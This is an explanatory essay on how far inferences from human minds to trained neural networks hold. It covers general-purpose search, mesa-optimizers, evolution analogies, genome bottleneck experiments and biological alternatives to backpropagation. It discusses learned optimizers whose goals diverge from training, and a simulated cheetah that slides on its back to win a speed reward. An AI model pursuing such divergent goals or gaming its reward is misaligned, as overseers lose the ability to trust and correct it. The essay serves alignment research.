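# Differences between human minds and trained neural networks, and what they do to inferences from one to the other

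## The argument from human minds to trained networks

A neural network is a program that gets its abilities from training. Engineers choose the data and write the training procedure, which sets the millions or billions of numbers that determine what the network does with an input. People also learn much of what they can do from experience, and researchers often look to the human mind for hints about what future networks will contain. One such inference is especially important in AI alignment, the field concerned with making AI systems pursue the goals their designers intend. The inference is that, because humans can adopt almost any goal and plan for it, a sufficiently capable trained network will also contain a general planning process that works for whatever goal it is given.

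A human-to-network inference goes from "human minds have this feature" to "trained networks will have it". Minds and networks differ in how they learn, what they learn from, how they process information and where their goals come from. Each difference may weaken the inference, strengthen it or leave it unchanged.

### One employee, a dozen jobs

In *What's General-Purpose Search, And Why Might We Expect To See It* (2022), the alignment researcher John Wentworth begins by listing twelve tasks that a man named Benito had to do in his job over a couple of years. They included building a prototype of an office, finding housing for 13 people at two days' notice, shipping books abroad in time for Christmas, setting moderation policy for the discussion site LessWrong, dealing with neighbours who complained about a party, and picking trial hires from hundreds of applicants. Benito did most of these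 tasks only once, and did them decently. Wentworth concludes that humans seem to have some general capacity for solving problems, which other people can direct at nearly any problem.

That capacity includes gathering information, keeping a model of the situation up to date, finding a plan and carrying it out. Wentworth concentrates on finding the plan and sets the other parts aside. He uses the term general-purpose search for a process that takes in a problem or goal from a fairly broad range and returns a plan that solves the problem or scores well on the goal. The process need not handle every problem one could write down, which would be computationally hopeless, but only a broad range of them, ideally in some realistic environment. It is retargetable, meaning that changing only the goal specification makes it plan for a different goal.

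Someone planning a trip to the grocery store searches for a plan mostly by spotting the tightest constraint and dealing with it before the looser ones. The calendar is tight, so the shopper finds an open slot first. Frozen food has to go straight home, which favors a slot at the end of the day. There are a dozen shops around, so the choice of shop can wait. The shopper hardly ever compares whole plans, although many readers picture "search" as a program that lists candidate plans and throws out the bad ones.

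In computer science, relaxation means ignoring most of a problem's constraints at first and solving the easy problem that remains. It produces heuristics, or rules of thumb, more or less automatically. If a maze had no walls, the shortest route to the exit would be a straight line, so straight-line distance can guide the search once the walls are back. The same heuristic works for any start and any exit. This matters to Wentworth's argument because a planner without heuristics is hopelessly slow, and a planner that needed new ones for every goal would not be general. He expects heuristics to depend a lot on the environment and only a little on the goal.

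His definition specifies a system's inputs and outputs but not how it works inside. Oliver Sourbut, in a comment under the post, found it slightly too general for that reason, since it seems to include the standard matrix calculation for fitting a line to data, which doesn't compare proposals. So evidence that a system behaves like a planner isn't necessarily evidence that it contains a separate part that someone could find and redirect.

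### What training does to a network

A network consists of many simple units, which engineers call neurons after the cells of the brain. Each unit multiplies every signal it receives by a number called a weight, adds up the products, and passes on a result. The weights correspond roughly to the strengths of synapses, the junctions through which one brain cell acts on the next. Before training, the weights are random. Training adjusts them to reduce the loss, a number that measures how badly the network is doing. The usual method, gradient descent, works out which direction of change in each weight would lower the loss, moves all the weights a small step that way, and repeats.

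Language models handle text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Most are transformers, which process all the input tokens in parallel through a fixed stack of layers. One run through the stack, called a forward pass, yields one new token. In pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, the model learns to predict the next token of existing text. The loss is high when the model gave the actual next token a low probability. Developers usually add other stages, including reinforcement learning, in which the system acts or writes an answer, receives a reward for the outcome, and training makes the rewarded behaviour more likely.

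Nobody programs a planner into the network. If one appears in the weights, it is because the small steps that lowered the loss happened to produce it. Wentworth gives an argument for why they would.

### Why training might produce a planner

The argument starts from *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (2019), which examines the possibility that training produces a network that itself runs an optimisation process. The paper calls such a network a mesa-optimizer and the training process the base optimizer. Some tasks, it argues, require a very complex policy (a rule that maps situations to actions), but base optimizers generally favour less complex solutions. Other things being equal, a base optimizer will therefore favour a highly compressed policy. A search procedure is one such policy, because it replaces a long record of what to do with short instructions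 for working it out.

Suppose a network is trained on only one long, complicated maze. A list of every turn would be long, while a program that finds a path through any maze is fairly short. Training that selects for short descriptions might therefore find the general program, even though it used only one maze. There is no such pressure toward a general solution when the task has no structure to exploit, as with randomly assigned labels, or when a few simple rules already give perfect play, as in tic-tac-toe.

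Wentworth gives a reason to think that network training favors compact policies. The fewer weights a policy needs, the more weights are free to take any value, so compact policies make up a larger share of the possible weight settings and training is more likely to find one. Ivan Vendrov disputes this in *Gradient descent doesn't select for inner search*. He also objects that search takes computation that a network with a fixed amount of it could use for a better policy.

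The next factor is the variety of problems a system meets in training. Doing well on many different problems requires generality, and compactness then favours a few general pieces over many specialised ones. Thane Ruthenis added in the comments that agents in the real world keep running into situations for which they could not have memorised an answer, and that where failure is fatal, this favours generality directly, even without a preference for short descriptions. Wentworth agreed that this point was important and had been missing.

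*Risks from Learned Optimization* has a small model of the effect of variety. Suppose an environment contains N different situations, each of which needs its own policy. Training supplies P bits of optimisation, where one bit is enough to halve the set of candidate policies. The network can also do some optimising of its own when it meets a situation; call that amount x, and let f(x) be what training must spend to obtain a network able to do it. Whatever training has left over goes into tuning the policy directly and has to stretch across all N situations. The total optimisation that reaches any one situation is then

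(P − f(x)) / N + x

and the model assumes that training picks the x that makes this largest. One more bit of x costs the tuning term f′(x)/N, so it pays as long as f′(x) is smaller than N. Say that a further bit of on-the-spot search would cost 1,000 bits of training. With ten situations the trade loses 100 bits per situation to gain one. With a million situations it loses a thousandth of a bit.

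The paper presents this as a toy model with questionable simplifications. The one that most favours the argument is probably the assumption that every situation needs a completely distinct policy. Real problems overlap, so tuning for one helps with others, and the effective N is smaller than the number of problems. The paper also predicted that, for many models of its time, most of the optimisation would happen in training, because developers used vastly more computation to train a model than to run it.

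The argument so far favours an optimiser with some goal, but not yet one that accepts any goal, which is the property Benito illustrates. Wentworth uses recursion to argue for this property. To find a route from Los Angeles to Seattle, a path-finding program looks for routes to places in between, such as Sacramento or San Francisco. The same program can find these shorter routes if it takes the destination as an input, but not if Seattle is built in. Breaking problems into subproblems is useful almost everywhere, and a planner that takes goals as inputs can do it very compactly. Wentworth therefore expects selection to favour retargetable planners, provided that the architecture is expressive enough and the environment varies enough.

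### Possibility and prediction

Benito's dozen jobs can support two claims, one much stronger than the other. The weaker claim is that a physical system with limited time and energy can take in an unfamiliar goal and produce a workable plan. One example is enough to prove this, however that system came about, and it refutes the view that planning of such breadth must be too slow to exist. The proof does not automatically extend to every network design, since a transformer might be unable to run the computation that a brain runs.

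As a prediction, the claim is that training will find such a system. One example from a different process is weak evidence for that. *Risks from Learned Optimization* uses evolution and the human brain as its main illustration, but a footnote calls the comparison "an evocative analogy (and, to some extent, an existence proof)", and the paper relies on its arguments about compactness and variety. Wentworth also separates the human example from the prediction. He describes planning in humans, then asks why it appears in them and whether to expect it in machine learning, and he answers with the argument from selection.

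The space of programs that training explores can include a useful program that training never reaches. Gradient descent moves by small improvements, so, as *Risks from Learned Optimization* notes, there has to be a path to the algorithm along which performance rises more or less steadily. A large part of a search algorithm may have to be in place before any of it helps. This requirement is easy to overlook. In the comments, jacob_cannell left it out when calling it "nearly tautological" that sufficiently trained systems will contain general search, on the grounds that training explores a space of programs that includes search algorithms, and these are often useful.

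### Retargeting an adult human

Wentworth has a practical reason to care whether networks contain such a planner. In *How To Go From Interpretability To Alignment*, he proposed aligning a network by finding its internal search process, finding its internal concept for what its designers want (such as the user's intention), and connecting the two. *The Plan* (2025), his yearly research update, still ends with that step.

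Rohin Shah, another alignment researcher, doubted in the comments that the systems people care about would work this way. He argued that retargetable search is a very specific hypothesis about how intelligence works, so it should start with a low probability, and that the arguments for it are weak. He also thought search was inefficient compared with heuristics. A model limited to 10^15 arithmetic operations cannot compare 10^100 plans. It might compare ten, or a million, but then most of the intelligence lies in the process that generated those plans, and changing the goal used to choose among them might not achieve much. Wentworth replied that this argument assumed search meant brute force.

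Shah then asked whether someone who could read a human adult's brain completely and edit it at will could easily retarget that person's search. Shah expected not. Wentworth expected "basically 'yes'", though he thought the result would be quite unlike a normal human, and he gave the list of Benito's jobs as evidence that people already retarget one another all the time. In the same reply he conceded that most people, in practice, "mostly just operate out of cache", meaning that they act on stored answers and habits and, when pressed, are unsure what to point their planning at. A person with one goal hardwired into the planner would pursue it single-mindedly, unlike ordinary people.

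Shah and Wentworth had been picturing different machines. Shah had in mind a system that consists entirely of search and has a single fixed goal. He saw no reason for training to keep such a system general when it could fill it with shortcuts for that goal. Wentworth meant something closer to a planning subroutine that the rest of the system calls with one subgoal after another. Shah replied that some other part must then decide what to plan for, and asked what would happen to that part when the engineers intervened. Wentworth answered that the engineers would set only the outermost goal and leave the planner free to call itself on subproblems. Shah granted that a trained network could plausibly have this structure. He still expected systems tuned to the domains of their training, with search in "a more cursory role", and gave this as his reason for expecting trouble with humans too.

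The concession narrows what the human case can suggest about networks. If people have a planner but use it only some of the time and do much else out of habit, the matching prediction is that networks do the same. Benito is no evidence for a network whose every action serves one explicit goal. His jobs also differ from the proposed surgery. When people give Benito a task, they are asking the whole person, who understands the request, agrees for his own reasons and fits the work in among his other concerns. His doing it well shows that the whole system accepts goals, but not that his brain has a slot where a goal can be inserted.

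Another commenter on the same post illustrated the point about shortcuts with Stockfish, a chess program that combines search with heuristics highly specialised for winning. If its goal were changed to maximising the number of pawns it ever has, the search would still run, but the heuristics and stored endgame solutions would be useless. The commenter expected the speed-ups from such specialisation to multiply, leaving general methods far behind specialised ones. The reply was that a system able to handle the range of tasks that makes AI dangerous must already be near the general end of the scale. The commenter answered that humans are uneven too, since they are far better at climbing mountains than at playing Go, and more inclined to pursue status than to build large cubes of iron. These examples suggest that retargetability is a matter of degree, and that a system usually loses some competence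 when its goal changes.

### The shared-cause rule

How well a finding about humans predicts a feature of trained networks depends on why humans have that feature. If a condition that produced it in humans also acts on networks during training, the finding is some evidence that networks have it too. If the feature came from something peculiar to humans, the finding should barely change our expectations about networks.

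A short formula makes this explicit. Let p be the probability that a trained network will have the feature, judged on every consideration except the human case. Let c be the probability that a shared cause produced it in humans, and q the probability that networks will have the feature given that there is a shared cause. Belief should then move from p to

c·q + (1 − c)·p

If p = 0.3, q = 0.9, and a shared cause is more likely than not, with c = 0.6, the result is 0.54 + 0.12 = 0.66, so the human case more than doubles the estimate. With c = 0.1, the result is 0.09 + 0.27 = 0.36, only slightly above p. These numbers are illustrative; nobody has measured any of the three. The shift always equals c times (q − p), so even a striking fact about humans moves the estimate very little when c is small. q can be less than 1 even when the cause is shared, because the cause may act more weakly on networks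 or their design may block its effect. The formula also slightly favors the inference, because it leaves the estimate at p when the cause is not shared, whereas someone who learns that human planning came from something networks lack might reasonably go below p.

Philosophers of science have studied the same structure in physics. Physicists predict that black holes emit faint thermal radiation, called Hawking radiation, which nobody has observed. The equations for sound in certain flowing fluids have the same form as those for light near a black hole, and experimenters have looked for the analogous effect in water waves and ultracold gases. In *Hawking Radiation and Analogue Experiments*, Dardashti, Hartmann and colleagues (2016) prove that such an experiment can raise the probability that black holes emit Hawking radiation, given a background assumption common to both systems whose truth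 would make both models more likely to be adequate. They also find that confirmation saturates, so that under plausible starting probabilities, even a very large range of different laboratory systems will not settle whether black holes emit the radiation. The shared-cause formula also has a limit, since further examples of planning animals might push c towards 1, but belief would not rise above q.

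*What we cannot learn from analogue experiments* (2018) criticises this analysis for presupposing that the common assumption is relevant to black holes. The mathematics passes support along a link that has to be established by other means, and the same holds for c. Dardashti and colleagues describe the older dispute behind this criticism, over whether analogies can confirm anything. The philosopher Mary Hesse thought that they sometimes can, where the two systems share a material property. Paul Bartha holds that an analogy can only make a conclusion plausible enough to take seriously, because the similarities it cites were already part of everyone's background knowledge. Human planning is background knowledge of this kind. The formula avoids the difficulty by leaving the human case out of p and then calculating the difference it makes.

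For some features there is decent evidence of a shared cause. Networks trained on vision, hearing or language develop internal representations that researchers can map onto brain recordings with simple linear transformations, and in several domains the networks that perform better also fit the brain data better. *The Information-Theoretic Imperative* (2025) argues that this agreement between systems with different histories points to a shared constraint, since an accident of one training procedure would be unlikely to recur in the other. In *Contravariance Theory*, Yamins and Nayebi (2026) express mathematically the idea that harder tasks have fewer solutions, which are therefore more alike.

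The first theorem shows that if the activity of two networks matches at two adjacent layers, up to a linear map and a shift, then many individual units must also match one for one. The guaranteed fraction is m/d, where d is the number of units in the layer and m is the smallest number of units whose nonlinear behaviour any solution to the task must use. If a task requires 80 units in a layer of 100, at least 80 per cent will have a counterpart in the other network. If it requires only five, the guarantee is 5 per cent. A second group of theorems shows that networks that agree at the last layer also agree at the earlier ones. These results hold for minimal solutions to hard tasks, with no spare units, and both networks in the proofs are artificial. The results also concern how systems represent their inputs, so extending the argument to planning would need a further argument that the task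 a network faces in training demands planning in the way that human life did.

Wentworth proposes two pressures that could explain planning. He claims that evolved and trained systems both favour compact solutions, and that varied problems make the compact solution a general one. If those pressures gave humans their planner and also operate in gradient descent, c is high. But someone who sets p high because compactness favours search, and then raises it again because humans, whom compactness shaped, have search, has counted the same reason twice. The human case adds a single trial in which these pressures may have produced a planner. That trial is evidence about q, and it is useful only if evolution and human learning exerted those pressures and network training exerts them too.

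## Evolution, lifetime learning and gradient descent

Two processes gave adult humans their ability to plan. Natural selection shaped the genome over hundreds of millions of years, and a brain grown from that genome then learned for a couple of decades. Training a network might correspond to either process. If it corresponds to evolution, the relevant human evidence is about what selection on genes can build, but if it corresponds to learning after birth, the relevant evidence is about what a brain learns in that period. In the second case, something else in AI has to correspond to what the brain had at birth.

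### Outer and inner algorithms

In 2021, the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes separated these cases in *Against evolution as an analogy for how humans will create AGI*. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means a machine with roughly the breadth of human ability.) In his terms, an outer algorithm searches for an inner algorithm and edits it. When engineers train a program to play Pac-Man, gradient descent is the outer algorithm and the Pac-Man player is the inner one. In human evolution, natural selection is the outer algorithm and the brain's way of turning sensations into actions is the inner one. This apparent similarity has led some people to expect that gradient descent will find a generally intelligent algorithm, as evolution did.

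Byrnes thinks it is a mistake to compare evolution to a training run, because the brain's algorithm itself learns, starting with almost no knowledge and spending years building a model of the world. He would rather compare the genome to the code that engineers write for training a network, learning within a lifetime to the training run, and an adult's thinking to the trained network. In this comparison, natural selection corresponds only to the engineers.

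He expects developers to keep using automated search to tune a few settings inside learning algorithms that people designed. But he doubts that a search will do most of the design work, leave its programmers with no idea how the result learns, and produce something that keeps building up knowledge after the search has stopped.

One of his reasons is that automated design works best for algorithms that need little computing power to run and are too intricate to write by hand, such as an image classifier, which has to capture the shapes and colours of trucks. A learning algorithm may occupy a computing cluster for weeks, but it rests on a few simple principles that people can work out. And if each candidate in a search had to learn about the world from scratch before it could be evaluated, a single trial might take months, and the search would gather far too little information to invent anything.

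Byrnes also describes a problem with training a learner that already knows a lot. Suppose training rewards a network for answering questions about a biology textbook. The network can succeed by learning from the book when given it, or by already having the contents stored in its weights. The more it already knows, the less it gains from being able to learn. This problem hardly arises in evolution, because a genome is far too small to hold everything an adult knows about the world, so the brain has to learn it. A large network can store much more in its weights than a genome can.

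### Learners inside trained networks

Critics replied in the comments that gradient descent had already produced a learner. GPT-3, a language model from 2020, could read a thousand-word article and answer questions about it without any change to its weights. Researchers call this in-context learning, and nobody programmed it. Byrnes agreed that GPT-3 learned in a sense, but he doubted that it could extend its knowledge indefinitely without further changes to its weights, partly because it could consult only a limited amount of text at a time. He had already said that this part of his argument was probably the weakest and invited objections to it.

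Another critic cited Co-Reyes and colleagues (2021), whose evolutionary search arrived at temporal-difference learning, a standard method for learning to predict rewards. Byrnes estimated that the search contributed at most 104 bits of information, as one formula added to what were probably thousands of lines of human-written code.

That estimate supports his view of deliberate searches for learning algorithms. In-context learning is harder to reconcile with his view, since it came out of ordinary pretraining, which doesn't have to run through a whole childhood of learning before each adjustment. Pretraining therefore resembles lifetime learning in what it changes, but it also resembles evolution because it produced an ability to learn. This mildly supports the prediction of a general planner, since a fairly general ability appeared in the weights even though the network had ample room to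 store knowledge instead.

### What survives each generation

Quintin Pope, another alignment researcher, also prefers to compare gradient descent with lifetime learning. Evolution changes genes, which influence thought only by building a brain that then learns, whereas gradient descent changes the weights that carry out the network's computation. The genome also has far fewer adjustable parameters than a large network, and the number of parameters strongly affects how a system learns.

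In *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, Pope adds that evolution and lifetime learning differ in what they keep. The sharp left turn is a predicted point at which an AI's abilities suddenly start growing much faster than its training had been improving them, as human abilities outran genetic change. Pope supposes that a brain makes two updates a second, or about 1.2 billion in a 20-year generation, while natural selection makes one update per generation. In most animals, death erases everything the brain learned. Humans pass some of it on through culture, and if only one part in 10,000 survives, culture still advances roughly 100,000 times as fast as genes do. These guesses are crude, but they could be wrong by a factor of a thousand without reversing the conclusion.

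AI developers put most of their computation into one large run and keep the weights, rather than training millions of networks, deleting them all and keeping a slightly better recipe. Pope concludes that the human jump came from a bottleneck that AI training lacks, so it is no evidence about how suddenly AI will improve. He attributes the breadth of human ability to the growing stock of knowledge, which brains could pass on with little change to their design. If he is right, Benito's dozen jobs are better evidence of what a learner can do in a rich culture than of what evolution built.

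### An argument that needs less resemblance

In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue from human evolution that strong selection for an outcome doesn't reliably produce a mind that wants that outcome, and that gradient descent offers no better guarantee. Natural selection favoured whatever spread an organism's genes, but it produced people who care about food, friendship and sex, and who use contraception.

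This argument relies less on the analogy than a prediction that networks will contain planners does, because one mismatch is enough to show that an optimisation process can produce one. Pope objects that human values came from each brain's own learning, guided by inborn reward circuitry, so a mismatch is to be expected when selection acts only on genes. He also notes that a modern city-dweller is a new brain that learned from different experience, not an ancestral human moved to a new environment. He calls the two different "training runs". This objection seriously weakens human evolution as a basis for forecasting how networks will behave in new situations, but it doesn't rule out a mismatch.

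In *Deep Differences Between AIs and Evolved Species*, an online supplement to the book, Yudkowsky and Soares say that natural selection and gradient descent both blindly adjust internal parameters until the outward behaviour comes right, but that the two processes differ in detail. Language models learn from human text and artificial exercises, while our ancestors had to find mates and allies in hunter-gatherer bands. Selection also had to work through a genome of about 750 megabytes, so it favoured simple solutions much more strongly than gradient descent does. A simple way for genes to build someone who looks like a good friend is to build a genuine one, because a complete guide to when betrayal is safe would need far more genetic information. A network has room for vast numbers of conversational patterns, so training needs the simple solution less.

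If selection favours compact solutions more strongly than gradient descent does, a compact general planner was more likely to appear in humans than it is in networks. Yudkowsky and Soares offer a "wild guess" that Llama 3.1 405B, an open language model from 2024, is mostly an enormous collection of fairly shallow memorised patterns, with some deeper structures among them. They add that the models of 2025 seemed less shallow.

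"Compact" may mean different things for genomes and networks. In the discussion under *Does evolution ~= AI have predictive power apart from doom?*, one commenter argued that a mutation is simple if it changes few genetic instructions, however much chemistry and brain growth it takes to carry them out. Networks, by contrast, are biased towards solutions that they can compute through many short circuits in parallel. A search procedure that is short to describe but slow to run therefore suits the genome better than a network of fixed depth. Others defended the evolution analogy for broad similarities, such as how both species and networks can lose old abilities when their environment or task changes. Those parallels are real, but they are too general to be evidence for a planner over a large set of habits.

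### How much a genome can hold

The human genome has about 3.1 billion base pairs. Each is one of four types, which takes two bits to record, so the genome can hold about 6.2 billion bits, or 775 megabytes. The brain has around 10^14 synapses. Storing a single bit for each would take 12.5 terabytes, about 16,000 times the genome's capacity.

Describing a synapse takes far more than one bit. Just identifying which of the roughly 10^10 neurons in the cortex a connection leads to takes about 33 bits, which raises the genome's shortfall to a factor of around 500,000. *Encoding innate ability through a genomic bottleneck* (Shuvaev, Lachi and colleagues, 2024) puts the gap for the cortex at five to six orders of magnitude, and *NeuroAI for AI Safety* (2024) puts it at six or more. Much of the genome is repetitive or has nothing to do with the brain, so the real shortfall is larger.

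Byrnes used a similar comparison to argue that people learn almost all their knowledge within their lifetimes. He later added the correction that a count of synapses doesn't measure stored information, because 100 trillion synapses in a perfectly regular grid would store none. He still thought his conclusion held under very conservative assumptions. The calculation shows that the genome can't list the brain's connections one by one, but the genome could still specify a great deal of useful structure through general rules.

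The genome's small size also doesn't rule out an inborn planner. A program that finds routes through any maze is short, and Wentworth expects general planners to be compact. A planning procedure could fit many times over in the genome's 775 megabytes, though an adult's knowledge of the world would not fit. Llama 3.1 405B has 405 billion weights, which take up about 810 gigabytes at 16 bits each, roughly a thousand times the size of the genome. Gradient descent adjusts all of these weights directly, so it can store a planner, a collection of habits or both.

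### What the genome does specify

Short rules can produce large structures. For example, the rule "connect to your four nearest neighbours" specifies a grid of any size. Growing nerve fibres find their targets using chemical markers on the surfaces of other cells, and many brain regions repeat the same small circuit.

Such rules can produce quite specific behaviour. Anthony Zador (2019), in *A critique of pure learning and what artificial neural networks can learn*, argues that most animal behaviour comes from the genome, and much less of it from clever learning algorithms. Closely related species of deer mice dig burrows of different length and complexity, and pups raised by foster mothers of another species still dig like their biological parents. *Stochastic Wiring of Cell Types Enhances Fitness by Generating Phenotypic Variability* (2024) describes fish whose neural activity experimenters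 had blocked throughout development. The fish could swim and respond appropriately to visual stimuli as soon as the activity returned, so they can't have learned to do so from experience.

Humans take much longer to mature, but they don't start blank either. Infants can tell faces apart soon after birth, and monkeys raised without seeing any faces prefer them on first exposure. Developmental psychologists think infants bring to learning a small set of early expectations about objects, number and other agents, which they call core knowledge. An expectation that appears early isn't always innate, since a baby of a few months has already had a lot of experience.

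Zador describes the inherited part as scaffolding. Young rats form a map of space in the hippocampus, a brain region involved in memory and navigation, the first time they explore outside the nest. The tendency to form the map is innate, but the map's contents depend on the place. Byrnes says that animals begin with instincts and "literally zero" knowledge, using "knowledge" to mean a web of concepts that supports prediction and planning. The two positions are closer than they sound, because a tendency to build maps isn't knowledge of any place. Planning might similarly combine inherited circuitry for comparing imagined futures with a learned model of the world that supplies their content.

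### Compressing networks through an artificial genome

Zador called the compression of the brain's wiring into DNA the genomic bottleneck, and proposed that it constrains the wiring in a helpful way. Shuvaev and colleagues tested this idea with pairs of artificial networks. In each pair, a large network performed a task, and a much smaller one took the labels of two units in the large network and returned the strength of the connection between them. Running the small network on every pair of units generated a full set of starting weights for the large one. The researchers trained the large network for a while, trained the small one to reproduce the resulting weights, restarted the large network from that imperfect copy, and repeated the cycle.

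A network with 636,010 parameters reached about 98 per cent accuracy on handwritten digits after normal training. When a smaller network with 1,973 parameters, 322 times fewer, generated the larger network's starting weights, the larger network scored 94 per cent with no further training. With 613 parameters in the smaller network, the score was 79 per cent, compared with 10 per cent for guessing. On CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs, starting weights compressed 92-fold gave 76 per cent accuracy before further training, compared with 89 per cent for a fully trained network. In the video game BeamRider, starting performance remained excellent up to roughly 3,500-fold compression.

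On CIFAR-10, the networks that inherited compressed weights began further along the usual learning curve but then learned no faster than usual. The inherited weights had mixed effects on learning new tasks. Weights from the digit task slightly slowed learning to recognise clothing. Weights from CIFAR-10 helped a great deal with photographs of house numbers, and for the early layers the compressed version worked better than a direct copy. Inheriting the last layers, which were specialised for the original categories, made learning slower than starting from random weights.

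Compression also changed the kind of solution. In a task that rewards a simulated cheetah for forward speed, ordinary training often led it to tumble or slide along on its back. Networks that started from weights compressed only 4.9-fold made it run in a conventional way. When the researchers raised gravity by half, these networks adapted much faster than direct copies of the uncompressed network.

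Hamidi, Khajehabdollahi and colleagues (2026), in *Distilling a Modular Reservoir Through a Genomic Bottleneck*, applied the method to a chain of identical modules, using a small network to generate the links between them. The chain had to remember longer and longer strings of digits. When the links are trained directly, each added module requires more weights, with a total of about 243,000 for the longest chain of 80-unit modules. The small network's parameter count stayed almost constant as the task grew. In modules with fewer than 60 units, the generated links also withstood random disturbance better than directly trained ones.

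These systems have advantages that evolution lacks. What the large network learns directly changes its artificial genome, whereas what a parent learns doesn't rewrite the DNA it passes on, and gradient descent replaces selection. None of the tasks required a system to plan for an unfamiliar goal. Still, the cheetah and memory-chain results support part of Wentworth's argument, because pressure for a short description did produce solutions that carried over to new conditions. They also suggest that ordinary training, which has no bottleneck, exerts less of that pressure.

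### Pretraining as evolution and childhood together

The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy maps the human stages onto AI differently. In an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, which Simon Willison quotes on his weblog, Karpathy said he was hesitant to take inspiration from brains because developers train models to imitate humans and don't run evolution. But in a text that MarketNews reposted, he calls pretraining "our crappy evolution". A model with billions of parameters needs a rich signal before rewards can usefully refine it, and internet text supplies one.

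Patel objected that evolution has to pack everything into DNA, so it comes closer to finding a learning algorithm than to storing knowledge. Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *On Dwarkesh Patel's Podcast With Andrej Karpathy* that Karpathy agreed the compression is remarkable and answered that the aim is to build useful things, which needn't be animals.

Karpathy is right that pretraining gives later training something to work with, as the genome does for a newborn. It also supplies language and facts that a child would take years to pick up. But it doesn't force what the network has learned through a bottleneck. *Model Connectomes* (2025) adds one to a small language model. Its evolution-like stage uses 4 billion tokens and repeatedly removes the weakest connections, until a quarter of the original 124 million remain, each recorded only as positive or negative. This inheritance takes up about 16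 megabytes, a fifteenth of the size of the full weights, and the model can then learn from a separate set of 100 million tokens. Even this is much milder compression than the human kind. Ordinary pretraining may reproduce human features that any good starting point would provide, but there is less reason to expect it to reproduce those that needed the bottleneck or a particular ancestral way of life.

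### Human features that lose support

Some human features clearly depend on inherited priors, including the attraction to faces, the readiness to map new places, hunger and other drives, and probably much of the concern for friends that Yudkowsky and Soares trace to life in small groups. Their presence in people is very weak evidence that networks will have them. A language model may learn all about faces and friendship, but the reason to expect this is its training data, and knowing about friendship is different from being a friend. An infant's ability to start learning from so little experience is also weak evidence that a network could do the same, since a network begins training with random weights.

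Inferences between human minds and neural networks have more support when they concern abilities that people acquire after birth. Algebra and chess, for example, are far too recent for natural selection to have wired them in, so people must learn them during their lifetimes. That learning is a closer counterpart of gradient descent than evolution is, although it takes place in an evolved brain.

General planning lies between these cases, because the genome calculation allows an inborn planner but doesn't require one. If people mostly learn to plan, the human example keeps much of its weight as evidence. If the genome builds the planner, that planner evolved under a pressure for compactness that gradient descent exerts only weakly, and over a long series of changing ancestral environments. The illustrative numbers used earlier (p = 0.3, q = 0.9, c = 0.6) gave an estimated probability of 0.66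 that a trained network will have a general planner. If doubt about where human planning comes from halves c to 0.3, the estimate falls to 0.48. If the weaker pressure for compactness also lowers q to 0.7, the estimate is 0.42, still above the 0.3 estimated without the human case.

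## How synapses and network weights are adjusted

When a student gets an algebra problem wrong, something in the student's brain has to change, and when a network's loss is high, its weights have to change. In both cases, a huge number of connections contributed to the error. Working out which connections caused it and how each should change is called credit assignment. Backpropagation does this for networks, but a brain could hardly carry out that calculation in the same form. Learning within a lifetime is the closest human counterpart of training, so inferences between humans and networks have the most support there. Even those inferences could be weaker if brains and networks learn by different rules.

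### One weight update

Take a network with one input x, one hidden unit and one output y. The hidden unit multiplies the input by a weight w₁ and passes on the product if it is positive, and zero otherwise. The output multiplies the hidden unit's activity h by a second weight, w₂. The loss L is half the squared difference between the output and the target t:

h = max(0, w₁x), y = w₂h, L = ½(y − t)²

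Let x = 2, w₁ = 0.5, w₂ = 0.8 and t = 1.8. Then h = 1 and y = 0.8, so the error y − t is −1 and the loss is 0.5.

Gradient descent needs the slope of the loss for each weight, meaning how fast the loss rises as that weight rises. A small increase in w₂ raises the output by h times as much, so its slope is (y − t)·h = −1. The weight w₁ affects the output only through the hidden unit. By the chain rule of calculus, its slope is the product of the effects along that path:

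(y − t) · w₂ · x = −1 × 0.8 × 2 = −1.6

If the hidden unit had been inactive, the slope would have been zero. Each weight now changes in the direction opposite to its slope. With a step size of 0.1, w₂ rises from 0.8 to 0.9 and w₁ from 0.5 to 0.66. The output becomes 1.188, and the loss falls from 0.5 to about 0.19.

The slope for w₁ includes the factor w₂ because the error travels back to the hidden unit across the output connection. In a larger network, each hidden unit adds up the errors of all the units it feeds, multiplying each error by the weight of the connection between them. Each earlier layer then does the same, so one backward sweep yields the slope for every weight in the network.

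### Why a brain cannot easily do the same

Backpropagation's backward pass uses the same weights as its forward pass. Synapses generally carry signals in one direction, as *The brain as a blueprint* (2025) points out, so a brain using backpropagation would need a second set of connections to carry error signals back. Each would have to match the strength of the corresponding forward connection, even as learning changed both. Researchers call this the weight transport problem, and *Assessing the Scalability of Biologically-Motivated Deep Learning Algorithms and Architectures* (2018) treats it as a central biological objection to backpropagation.

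A network trained by backpropagation runs forward, stores the activity of every unit, and then runs backward using the stored values. *Learning by Steering the Neural Dynamics* (2025) lists the separate phases and the storage among the obstacles to the brain learning this way. It also lists evidence that a synapse in the cortex changes according to the activity of the two neurons it joins, perhaps with a chemical signal that reaches many synapses at once. Under backpropagation, the change to a weight depends on every unit downstream.

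*A deep learning theory for neural networks grounded in physics* (2021) notes that neurons would also have to send two very different kinds of signal, their ordinary activity on the way forward and a signed error on the way back. A neuron's firing rate can't be negative, so it would need some special code to send an error of −1.

*Applications of the Free Energy Principle to Machine Learning and Neuroscience* (2021) argues that these difficulties are smaller than they look. The final update is just the error at the receiving unit times the activity of the sending unit. In the example, the hidden unit's error is −0.8 and the input is 2, which gives the slope of −1.6. This is close to Hebbian learning, the classic rule that a connection strengthens when the neurons at both ends are active together. The remaining problem is getting the error, or something that does the same job, to the receiving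 neuron.

### Rules that a brain could follow

A network can learn without copied weights. In feedback alignment, errors travel back through fixed random connections. If the return connection in the example had a strength of 0.3 instead of 0.8, the slope for w₁ would be −0.6, and w₁ would rise only to 0.56. If the return connection were negative, w₁ would at first move the wrong way. The method can still work because the forward weights also change, and over time they roughly align with the random ones.

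Direct feedback alignment sends the output error straight to each layer through that layer's own fixed random connections. Lin, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Nonlinear Direct Feedback Alignment for Scalable Backpropagation-Free Training*, tested it on the CIFAR-10 photographs. In a small network, it reached 72 per cent accuracy, against 81 per cent for backpropagation. In a 32-layer network split into 16 modules, it reached 61 per cent, against 92 per cent for backpropagation. They attribute the lower accuracy to the fixed connections, because a hidden unit's effect on the output changes with activity in the rest of the network. When they gave each feedback path a small trainable network, accuracy in the deep network rose to 82 per cent.

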